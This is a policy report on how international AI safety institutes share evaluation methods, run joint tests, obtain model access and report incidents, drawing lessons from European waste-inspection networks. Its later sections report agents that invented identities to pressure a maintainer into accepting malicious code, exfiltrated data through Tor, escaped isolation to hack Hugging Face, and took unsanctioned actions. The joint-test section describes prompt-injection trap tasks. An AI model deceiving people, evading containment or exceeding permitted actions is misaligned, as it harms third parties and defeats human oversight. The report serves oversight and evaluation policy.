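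Besides the question of what to share, members left four questions open. They hadn't settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They also hadn't agreed on what evaluators with little money should do first, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system, such as a hospital booking assistant, and not just the model inside it.

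In July 2026 the members turned part of this consensus into detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade, often with another AI model's help. The hacking test with a hundred flawed programs shows how the main steps work.

The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, such as judging whether the model could help criminals, and the exact ability to measure. "Breaking into a program with a known type of flaw, without human help" is specific enough to measure, while "hacking" is too vague.

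A benchmark is a ready-made set of test tasks. Before choosing one, the evaluator checks that the tasks match the purpose, that they aren't so easy that all leading models do equally well, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

The evaluator records the exact model version, how much reasoning the model may do before answering, and whether its safeguards are on. The evaluator also records which company runs the model, because some providers use compressed versions that perform worse. Answers can vary between runs even when the evaluator sets the model's deliberate randomness to zero.

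**Elicitation** means drawing out the ability that the test is meant to measure, for example by rewording instructions that the model has misunderstood. If an evaluator refines the instructions on the same tasks used for the final score, that score will be inflated. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the method, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

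This division makes the final score less precise. With a hundred programs, the final score might come from only 25. If the model breaks into ten of them, it scores 40 per cent, with a usual margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Using all hundred programs would reduce that margin to about 10 points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an institute with a small test would do better to practise on tasks from another source.

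Evaluators should use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, even if they adapt the instructions to each one. When an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

The evaluator keeps a full record of what the model received and did, the grader's decisions, and the version of the test software. Reading these logs can reveal that the model found the answers in a file left on the test computer, that it failed only because it misread the instructions, or that it wrote that it was probably being tested.

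### The American draft behind the guidance

The guidance builds on *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft on automated testing that NIST released for public comment in early 2026. It takes three principles of test design from the draft: make results comparable, keep conditions realistic and control costs. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail on many points. The network mainly adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation, which the draft calls "performance optimisation".

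NIST said in February that the members' consensus reflected many of US CAISI's existing efforts, including this draft. That fits Raustiala's finding that rules in such networks tend to spread from stronger regulators to weaker ones. But the guidance also relies on a testing guide from Singapore and on AISI's elicitation method, so it is more of a joint product than NIST's statement suggests.

Starting from one member's draft saved time, and the network had guidance about twenty months after its launch. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that formal international standards bodies are slow and typically revise a standard every five years. It rates a small group of like-minded countries highly for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, because most of the world has no part in the decisions.

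It also points out that voluntary standards can become binding when lawmakers refer to them. This is most likely to happen in the EU, where developers of general-purpose AI can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code already calls for tests to be valid and reproducible, and the EU AI Office could treat the network's guidance as a good way to meet that part of the code.

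That prospect could make the next agreement harder, because US CAISI's mandate to resist burdensome foreign rules gives its officials a reason to oppose precise wording that Brussels might later enforce. European governments accepted common inspection criteria in 2001 partly because the criteria weren't binding. The AI institutes may likewise have to make their rules less clear if they want every member to sign.

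### One model, two scores

Two institutes can follow the guidance carefully and still report different scores for the same model. Suppose the model always breaks into 20 of the hundred programs in the hacking test, never breaks into another 40, and has an even chance of breaking into each of the other 40 on every attempt.

The British institute gives the model one attempt per program. The model breaks into all 20 easy programs and, on average, half of the 40 uncertain ones, so its average score is 40 per cent.

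Singapore's institute gives the model five attempts at each program and counts a program as broken if any attempt succeeds, a rule that testers call "pass@5". If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all five on an uncertain program is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. The model therefore breaks into about 39 of the 40 uncertain programs. With the 20 easy ones, its score is 59 per cent.

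Singapore could get other scores from the same five attempts:

| Rule for counting a program as broken | Uncertain programs broken, on average | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 39 of 40 | 59% |
| At least three of five succeed | 20 of 40 | 40% |
| All five succeed | 1 of 40 | 21% |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. A bank worried about criminals should look at the 59, because a criminal can usually try again. A security firm that wants to test its clients' systems with the model may care more about the 21, because it needs a tool that works every time.

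If Singapore keeps its logs, it can calculate the score the British would have found by averaging over single attempts, but the British can't calculate a five-attempt score from their results. A model that always breaks into 40 programs and never into the others would score 40 per cent with either one attempt or five. A model with a 40 per cent chance on each attempt at every program would also score 40 per cent with one attempt, but 92 per cent with five. An institute that has the resources should therefore run several attempts, even if it plans to publish the single-attempt score.

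Under the guidance, evaluators should document the number of attempts and the scoring rule, so a careful reader could find out why the two scores differ. But the guidance sets no standard number of attempts, and its glossary doesn't define "pass@k", the general name for Singapore's rule. Similar gaps made European inspection figures hard to compare. The members could make their scores comparable by agreeing to report the average single-attempt score alongside any other. Singapore would then publish both 40 and 59, and readers wouldn't mistake the difference for a change in the model.

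### Whether measurement should come first

The network's new name and guidance put measurement at the centre of its work. The example above supports this choice, because two institutes that can't agree on whether a model scored 40 or 59 will find it hard to agree on whether it is dangerous. Governments with very different views of regulation can also work together on measurement. If the network had begun by asking which models companies should be allowed to release, it might have lost the United States straight away.

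The opposite worry is that the institutes will spend years perfecting the easier part. The July guidance leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they couldn't do before. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an institute could follow every step and still be unable to tell a minister whether a score of 59 per cent calls for action. Together, these omissions cover much of what a government needs to know about danger.

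Automatic grading adds to the problem. The guidance warns that it can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to score. Checking whether a model broke into a program is much easier than checking whether it gave an angry employee a workable plan for sabotaging a water plant.

IMPEL also began with procedures, but European inspectors already had limits to enforce. When they measured the discharge from a chemical works, they could compare it with the limit in the permit. The AI institutes are developing the measuring method without an agreed limit, so better measurement alone won't lead to a decision as it can for an inspector.

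Measurement is still a sensible place to start, as long as the harder subjects follow soon. The guidance says that future publications may cover them, and members already plan to work on agents. In the meantime, members could settle the open question about risk models for tests of dangerous abilities. For the hacking test, a risk model might describe a criminal who chooses a clinic, finds a flaw in its systems, breaks in, avoids detection and demands a ransom. The test covers only finding the flaw and breaking in. A short note explaining this beside the score would help a minister more than a more precise score would. Tests of harmless abilities, such as translation, wouldn't need a risk model.

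### Could the institutes review each other?

A version of IMPEL's peer review looks feasible for the AI institutes, and the July guidance could supply most of the questionnaire. Reviewers could ask how the host chose its last test, whether it kept the practice tasks separate from the final ones, and who checked the automatic grades.

The reviews would take little staff time. IMPEL designed its trial so that each of the EU's fifteen countries would lend one reviewer for one week a year and could have a review every five years. Ten AI institutes could keep the same schedule with two reviews a year, but five years is too long in a field where methods change within months. If they held five reviews a year with three reviewers each, every institute could have a review every two years and would lend about a week and a half of staff time a year.

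Reviewers of AI tests could also check more than IMPEL's teams could. During the visit, they could read the logs of a finished test of a public model and rerun part of it. If the host reported 40 per cent and the reviewers got 60 with the same settings, they would have found a discrepancy that they might have missed in a week of conversation. A small difference would prove little, because the model's answers vary and its provider may have changed it since the first test.

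Confidentiality is the main obstacle, as it is for staff exchanges, so the first reviews should use only public models. Reviewers would learn whether the host tests competently, but not whether it stands up to a company that dislikes a result. They could ask about this in general terms, for example whether developers may see draft reports and what changes they may request.

The EU AI Office would need special treatment because it can fine companies. IMPEL's report discussed a similar problem and rejected the option of a separate secretariat to keep confidential review work apart from work with the Commission. The AI institutes could agree that the Office sends only technical staff who don't work on enforcement, and that nobody uses a review as evidence against a company. Without such terms, hosts would probably show their visitors very little.

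The members also differ more than Europe's inspectorates did. AISI tests models before release, while some other members do much less testing, so a single quality score would be unfair as well as hard to design. IMPEL's experience suggests that strong institutes would volunteer first and that the visitors would learn as much as the hosts. The network could therefore include someone from a smaller institute, such as Kenya's, in every review team and offer that institute the next review.

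## Inspecting and testing jointly, and sharing access to models

Two authorities can agree on a method in writing and still apply it differently, often without noticing until they use it on the same thing at the same time. European waste inspectors have worked side by side in this way since 2003, and the AI institutes have published three joint tests since November 2024. The institutes need permission before they can run such tests on the newest models.

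### How a waste-shipment round worked

IMPEL calls its rounds of inspections Enforcement Actions. The third, in 2012 and 2013, had three inspection periods each year. Environmental inspectors checked shipments on roads, in ports and at rail terminals, usually with help from police or customs. Some countries also inspected companies that produce, store or treat waste. Inspecting on the same dates makes it harder for exporters to switch to a quieter port, which IMPEL calls "port hopping".

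Inspectors carried out administrative checks, reading paperwork such as a ship's cargo list to pick out suspicious consignments, and physical inspections of the cargo itself. They then noted on a common form whether the cargo was waste crossing a border, whether it broke the Waste Shipment Regulation and what happened next. Each country uploaded its results to the project's online platform, and the Scottish agency and a consultant combined the national figures.

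In a typical case, Austrian inspectors stopped a lorry carrying building material containing asbestos from Italy to Germany, and found that its papers were incomplete and it was on the wrong route. The case ended in a fine of €4,000. In another case, the Polish authorities ordered a company to have scrapped cars treated in Poland instead of shipping them to Egypt, and the company sued the authorities.

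IMPEL estimated that the work took about 2,040 days. It assumed that 100 inspectors each spent 18 days on joint inspections, and added time for forms, meetings and management. The report on the next round gives almost the same number for each year, so the true total for 2012 and 2013 may be about twice as high, which would still be a modest effort for thirty countries.

### Why the violation rates are a poor measure of compliance

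Of the thirty countries, 24 reported results. They recorded 22,414 transport inspections, of which 3,162 concerned waste shipments, and found 1,011 violations. That is a rate of 32 per cent. Olley, Ross and O'Shea, in *TFS Enforcement Actions*, give the figures for the following round, when the rate fell by almost half:

| Round | Countries reporting | Waste shipments inspected | Violations | Violation rate |
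| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2011 | 29 | 3,897 | 833 | 21.4% |
| 2012–2013 | 24 | 3,162 | 1,011 | 32.0% |
| 2014–2015 | 26 | 4,923 | 815 | 16.6% |

IMPEL attributed the rise to inspectors becoming better at choosing which shipments to open. The numbers would also fit exporters behaving worse in 2012 and then improving. Imagine two countries where one shipment in ten is illegal. Inspectors in the first open 50 shipments at random and find about five violations, a rate of 10 per cent. Inspectors in the second open 50 shipments based on police tips and find 30 violations, a rate of 60 per cent, even though exporters in both countries break the law equally often.

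Some countries didn't disclose how they selected shipments, and none recorded how many inspections it made by each method, so nobody can correct the rates for targeting.

National violation rates in 2012–2013 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Croatia and Estonia found no violations, but they inspected only 13 and 4 waste shipments. Poland inspected 393 and found 19 violations, under 5 per cent. Switzerland recorded 114 violations in 62 inspections, so IMPEL capped its rate at 100 per cent. Norway reported 323 violations, nearly a third of the total. Without Norway and Switzerland, the overall rate would have been 21 per cent, about the same as in the previous round. The apparent jump in the overall rate may therefore be mostly due to changes in what these two countries did or recorded.

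In the first year, several countries also counted some inspections twice, recording a physical inspection again as an administrative one because the inspector had also looked at the papers. IMPEL corrected this for the second year, but the first-year errors still make the total of 22,414 too high, so it makes little sense to compare it with the 26,705 inspections of the previous round.

The outcomes for the illegal shipments are more informative. The authorities issued 462 warnings and 190 penalties, sent 147 shipments back and prepared 39 cases for prosecution. Returning a shipment requires cooperation from the country it came from, so the 147 returns are decent evidence that the contacts worked. They don't show how many shipments would have gone back without a joint round.

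### INECE's inspections at seaports

INECE tried the same idea across continents, without a common regulation. *International Hazardous Waste Inspection Project at Seaports*, by Heiss, Ruessink and colleagues, describes a first round in June and July 2010. The participants were authorities in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Panama, the United Kingdom and the United States. INECE supplied a guidance document, forms, a helpdesk and a password-protected website. Each country could act on intelligence, inspect at random or work directly with one foreign port. Each also decided what to tell the others, which avoided arguments about sensitive information.

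The participants returned forms on 74 targeted inspections. They had found violations in 39 (53 per cent) and were still investigating six others. Most offenders had mislabelled their cargo, for instance by declaring broken televisions as second-hand goods. Nineteen illegal shipments went back to the country of export.

Authorities in Bremen and Antwerp worked together to keep broken televisions from being shipped to Ghana. A container of nearly 300 used televisions had left Bremen, and Belgian inspectors in Antwerp found that some were waste. At Belgium's request, customs officers in Bremen took the container back and had the sender unload it while an expert looked at every set. More than 100 didn't work or were damaged. The sender had to dispose of those legally, then reloaded the rest for Ghana.

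The 53 per cent figure measures compliance no better than IMPEL's rates do, because inspectors had picked most of these containers on suspicion. Finding no violations doesn't establish compliance either. Officials in Vancouver found many violations in 2006 and none in 2010. They thought that earlier prosecutions might have deterred exporters, but also that exporters might have switched ports or changed their labels, or that three or four weeks was too short to tell.

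Participants asked for a repeat with more preparation and about three months for inspections, and INECE ran a second seaport project in 2012. By then the network had probably done some lasting good in Kenya, which had prepared for the 2010 round but could not carry out any inspections in time. Dill and Kopsick surveyed officials there in the summer of 2012 for *Improving cooperation between customs and environmental agencies*. Customs officers in Mombasa used to call in environmental experts only when they suspected a violation, but by the time of the survey two senior environmental inspectors worked with them at the port every day. Dill and Kopsick credit this change to a regional network of five East African countries that grew out of INECE's training. The Kenyans still had no secure way to share intelligence, which they said compromised investigations and put staff at risk.

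### The AI institutes' three joint tests

The AI institutes' joint tests resemble these rounds in having a shared plan, common instructions and a division of work, but they differ in purpose. The institutes test together mainly to find out whether their methods work.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the published reports on all three exercises and had found no later one by October 2026:

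| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking skills | Singapore, Japan, Australia, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Not named | AI agents: fraud and leaks in nine languages; hacking skills | Singapore, France, South Korea, United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |

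The first exercise was a pilot. The American institute ran the test in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members contributed ideas, but the report names only the three leaders.

The second tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in a language such as Farsi or Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine participants, all the network's members except the United States. American officials did, however, comment on the hacking tests. The members translated over 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them on the two models in all ten languages, and an AI "judge" and human reviewers then scored the answers.

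In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points. Models also sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19 per cent in Japanese. An institute that relied on automatic scoring alone could easily report a difference between languages that came from the judge rather than the models.

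### What the test of AI agents found

The third exercise is the most instructive because it tested agents, which do things as well as answer questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on it for nine members, again without the United States. In the part Singapore led, each agent got 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as an email account. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the trap, or asked the user a question when the safe course was unclear.

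The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer, the best pass rates had reached about 99 per cent. Seah and colleagues cautiously interpret this gap as a sign that safety is harder for agents, which is plausible given its size. But part of the gap reflects the agents' limited ability, because failing to carry out a harmless task could also count as a failure. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

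Small differences between these scores mean little, because the institutes ran each task only once per model and language. With 156 tasks, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Some agents also identified the setting as artificial. One created a fake identity for a social security application and then wrote that such "simulations" should be used responsibly.

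The AI judges did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient. If an agent began a fraud and then paused to ask a question, a judge might pass it because it had not finished the fraud, whereas a human tended to fail it for starting.

The institutes divided the work better in the part on hacking, which AISI led. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute first ran two models under the same conditions to make sure that their setups matched. Each then changed different settings, such as the wording of the instructions or how much text the model could produce before the test stopped. One institute alone would have needed much longer to try them all.

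Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit hardly helped, even though one model had hit the limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder benchmark. The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 tasks on some of its ten attempts and failed them on others. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty about a model's success rate, and going from five to ten added little. The joint testing therefore gave a practical answer to how many attempts to run, which the network's later guidance leaves open.

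The United States contributed to this part without being there. The institutes used a version of the harder benchmark that US CAISI had published.

### Who ran the models and who did not

The institutes that led each exercise also ran its main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so in all three exercises. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Canada's staff translated and checked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, so wealth alone doesn't explain the division of work.

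In the second exercise, Kenya's staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Singapore then ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but the Kenyan staff, who were best placed to notice a bad score in Kiswahili, had little control over how the scoring worked.

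Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that taking part in this way gives an institute no real authority over testing. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They concede that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully, and that the documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a different role.

The criticism seems right about skills, even if nobody intended the result. Running a test involves broken tools, crashed programs and dozens of small decisions that never appear in the final report. Inspectors in Mombasa learned to check containers by doing it themselves. An institute that only reviews finished records will still depend on Singapore the next time. Anyone can download the models named in the first two exercises, so testing them required no company's permission. Kenya seems to have lacked computing power.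 Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that its institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but no documented computers of its own for testing.

### Joint tests of unreleased models

Only the British and American institutes have published joint tests of models that companies had not yet released. They reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 the following month. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that both institutes had also found weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, which the companies then worked to repair. This work is the closest the AI institutes have come to a joint inspection like those in which two environmental inspectorates check the same container.

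Joint testing depended on the consent of two companies and the goodwill of two governments, and in 2026 the American government became less predictable. In July the Trump administration was deciding which businesses could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In August the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish the text, the measures or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A foreign institute therefore can't tell from the published record which tests its American colleagues have already done.

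On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A White House office had asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). An American official defended this as normal policy for models from American companies. The government made the request because it wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

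The companies complied. Anthropic limited AISI's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

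As far as the public record shows, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and AISI was testing models before release again by December. But an institute may have less than three weeks with a model before launch. The American reason is also awkward for every other member. If a new model is so good at finding security flaws that the US government wants to repair its own systems first, the British and Japanese governments need to repair theirs at the same time.

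### Levels of access

"Access" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what a tester can learn and in who can take them away:

| Level | What the tester can do | Who can refuse or withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable model | Run it on the institute's own computers, study its internal workings and change its safeguards | Nobody, once copies are public |
| Ordinary use of a company's service | Send requests and read the answers, with the safeguards on | The developer |
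| Special access to a released model | Switch off some safeguards or read the model's full reasoning | The developer |
| Access before release | Test while there is still time to change the model or warn others | The developer, and in practice the US government for American models |

AISI has had the last two levels of access. In a 2026 test of hacking agents, it used seven models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, according to *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Anthropic and OpenAI objected that the conditions didn't reflect ordinary use. That is true, but testers want this level of access because someone who gets around the safeguards won't be an ordinary user either.

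Access can also differ between companies within a single test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave models the role of research assistant in an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage by a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, two other Anthropic models or OpenAI's GPT-5. It could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, only for the Anthropic models.

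This matters because bad work looks much the same whether the model made a mistake or spoiled it on purpose. The written reasoning may reveal the intention, although a model could leave it out. So "no sabotage found" rests on less evidence for GPT-5 than for the others, and a partner institute that received only the four verdicts would not know that. Institutes that share results should always state the level of access next to the score.

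AISI is the clearest case of an institute left waiting, but it still has far better access than most members. The others rarely appear in such news, perhaps because a company can't withdraw early access that an institute never had. Even ordinary use can be uncertain for a small evaluator. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked at programmes through which AI and cloud companies give researchers free use of models or computers, and found that none renews automatically. When African researchers built Uhura, a test in six languages, they relied partly on free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models they were testing.

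### Three ways to share

In the most generous arrangement, the developer would give each institute an account on the unreleased model and let it run whatever tests it liked. Japan could test in Japanese, and Kenya could try frauds that target mobile payments. The institutes could also check each other's surprising results within hours. With ten institutes, though, this would require ten sets of terms and create ten places where a password could leak. The developer would also see every institute's secret test questions, because the tests would run on its computers.

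Sending a visiting tester requires less from the company, which would have to approve only one named person working under the host's security rules. INECE did roughly this in June 2010, when Dutch and Belgian inspectors spent three days helping with inspections in the port of Tema in Ghana. In that case the experienced inspectors travelled, whereas the less experienced tester would have to travel to the institute that has the unreleased model. The visitor can vouch for the test back home, but one person can't do much testing during two weeks in a foreign office and can't repeat any of it after leaving.

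The third way is to let one institute test for everyone. Most of the joint exercises worked this way, which saves a lot of labour. In the fraud and leakage test, two agents doing 156 tasks in nine languages produced about 2,800 records. Singapore generated them all on one system, and each partner then reviewed between one and three languages. With an unreleased model, only the testing institute would need access, so only that institute could leak it. The weakness is that any mistake it makes affects everyone's results. If Singapore had misconfigured a tool, every language would have shown the same odd result, and nobody else could have rerun the main test to find out why.

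The right choice depends on the model. There is little reason for one institute to do all the testing of a downloadable model, and members without the computers to run it could use a partner's. Companies are unlikely to agree to ten accounts for an unreleased model, so one institute should test it for all. The others should write the tasks and have at least one visitor in the room, and a different institute should take charge next time. The partners could then repeat part of the test on the day of release. If their scores differed clearly from the early ones, they would know that either the model or the test had changed.

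All three ways need the developer's agreement, and terms that let AISI use a model for its own tests may not cover tasks sent from Nairobi. An institute should ask for that agreement when it first negotiates access, because it will have no time in the two weeks before a launch.

### Dependence on a few companies

Waste inspectors don't need an exporter's consent, and there are thousands of exporters, so no single one can stop a round of joint inspections by refusing to cooperate. The AI institutes do need companies' consent, and few companies build frontier models. If two or three of them withhold their newest models, there may be hardly any frontier models left to test jointly.

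This affects what an institute dares to do as well as what it can see. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues define independent evaluation partly by whether a tester can publish unwelcome findings without risking future access. Working jointly could help, because a company would find it harder to punish ten institutes for a shared report than one for its own. It could also make matters worse if members who fear losing access persuade the rest to soften the report.

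Because most of the leading companies are American, concentration also lets one government reach several of them at once. In September 2026, a request from one office in Washington reached two of them. In the waste trade, an exporting country's government could not have closed the port of Rotterdam to Dutch inspectors just by asking.

Concentration does have an advantage, because all ten members can learn something about a product their citizens use from one good test of one model. By contrast, IMPEL needed some 2,000 days of work and still saw only a small part of Europe's waste traffic. The institutes also don't depend on anyone for access to models that people can download. They could run a joint round of tests on these models twice a year, whatever a company or the White House decides, and put Kenya and Canada in charge.

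## Reporting incidents across borders

Incidents come without notice, unlike joint tests, which institutes can plan months ahead. The first to know is often a company with reasons to keep quiet. Before a report helps anyone abroad, it has to go through six steps: detecting the incident, telling the people who can stop it, judging how serious it is, warning other countries, following up, and working out the lessons. In July 2026, one of the AI institutes had to do this itself.

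### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at their best. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents had been acting on the real internet since 25 July.

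In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its staff then read them and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They judged each action by the harm it could have done. They found that no harm had resulted, but in several cases only because an alert human had prevented it.

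Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and together they notified the users whom the agent had contacted. AISI is checking its older tests for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR. It advises other testers to justify internet access each time they grant it, watch tests while they run, and check that the tasks can be solved as intended. A faulty instruction had led some agents to conclude wrongly that they could not finish without breaking the test's limits.

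The account doesn't mention a warning to partner institutes, although AISI may have sent one privately. The institutes had good reason to want one, because AISI describes its settings as common practice in frontier testing. The account was public by 9 September, when Anthropic referred to it. An institute that relied on AISI's website may therefore have kept running similar tests for up to six weeks.

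### How an illegal waste shipment goes back

Waste inspectors have a routine for warning each other, much of it set by law. In 2010, for example, customs officers in Bremen took back a container of broken televisions after a message from Antwerp.

Under Article 24 of the EU's 2006 waste regulation, an authority that discovered an illegal shipment had to inform the other authorities concerned immediately. If the exporter was at fault, the authority in the sending country normally had 30 days from that notice to make sure the waste came back. The Basel Convention sets the same period for countries outside the EU, and the EU's 2024 regulation keeps the duty to take waste back.

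The authority in the exporting country also has a financial reason to act. The exporter should take the waste back and pay for its return, but if the exporter has disappeared or gone bankrupt, the authority may have to arrange the return itself at public expense. An official in Bremen who ignores a message from Antwerp therefore risks breaking the law and leaving the authority to cover the cost. The Belgian authorities also have the evidence, because the container is in their port.

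The regulation also covered the most likely dispute, which was whether the televisions were waste or second-hand goods. If the two authorities could not agree, they had to treat the televisions as waste. Without this rule, a sending country could have delayed a return by disputing that they were waste.

An AI institute that warns a colleague abroad can't count on any of this. A harmful action can't be sent back like a shipment, so the nearest equivalent is for the developer to repair or withdraw the model. The EU AI Office can order that for models on the European market, but US CAISI has no power to do so.

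The country receiving a waste shipment usually finds the problem and tells the sending country. Information about AI incidents often has to travel in the opposite direction, because the developer finds the problem in its own records while the people affected don't know about it. A foreign government can't ask about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the company must have a duty to report it.

### What companies must report

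The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines in days. A separate article of the Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be reported to national authorities.

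California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature replaced the Act's original text in 2026. The version passed in 2025 could cover a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The new text, as the New York State Senate publishes it, uses California's narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

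- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning roughly that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

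The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions of an incident. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
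| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The serious incidents described above; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | The four events | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
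| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same four events | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Both states, if people are in imminent danger | The same four events, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The laws also cover different models. Both states' rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes that the extra duties apply from 10²⁵. A developer whose model used half the states' threshold would report only to the EU.

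The text of New York's law has not changed since April, judging by Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), a copy of the neighbouring section checked in late October. The state is now preparing to enforce the law. In November, its new office opened registration for large developers and the attorney general set up an AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

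Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal AI law by September 2026. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that if it does, companies may be able to follow federal rules instead of some state ones. In New York, a company that reports incidents under federal rules must still send the state a copy of each report.

None of these laws would clearly have covered what happened at AISI. The agent deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt. AISI called the episode the clearest real-world sign so far of the risks from autonomy and deception, but it falls outside both American definitions.

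A better-known incident that month is harder to classify. OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). These agents did get around their developer's barriers, but a company lawyer could argue that they deceived no one at OpenAI, or that the episode did not raise the risk of catastrophe. The incident fits better under the EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches.

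### The OECD's common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident much more broadly, as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm need not be serious. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, the OECD calls it a hazard.

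In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting both. Its 29 criteria, most of them optional, include the date, the kind and severity of harm, the people affected, and the system's task. Countries can add their own questions.

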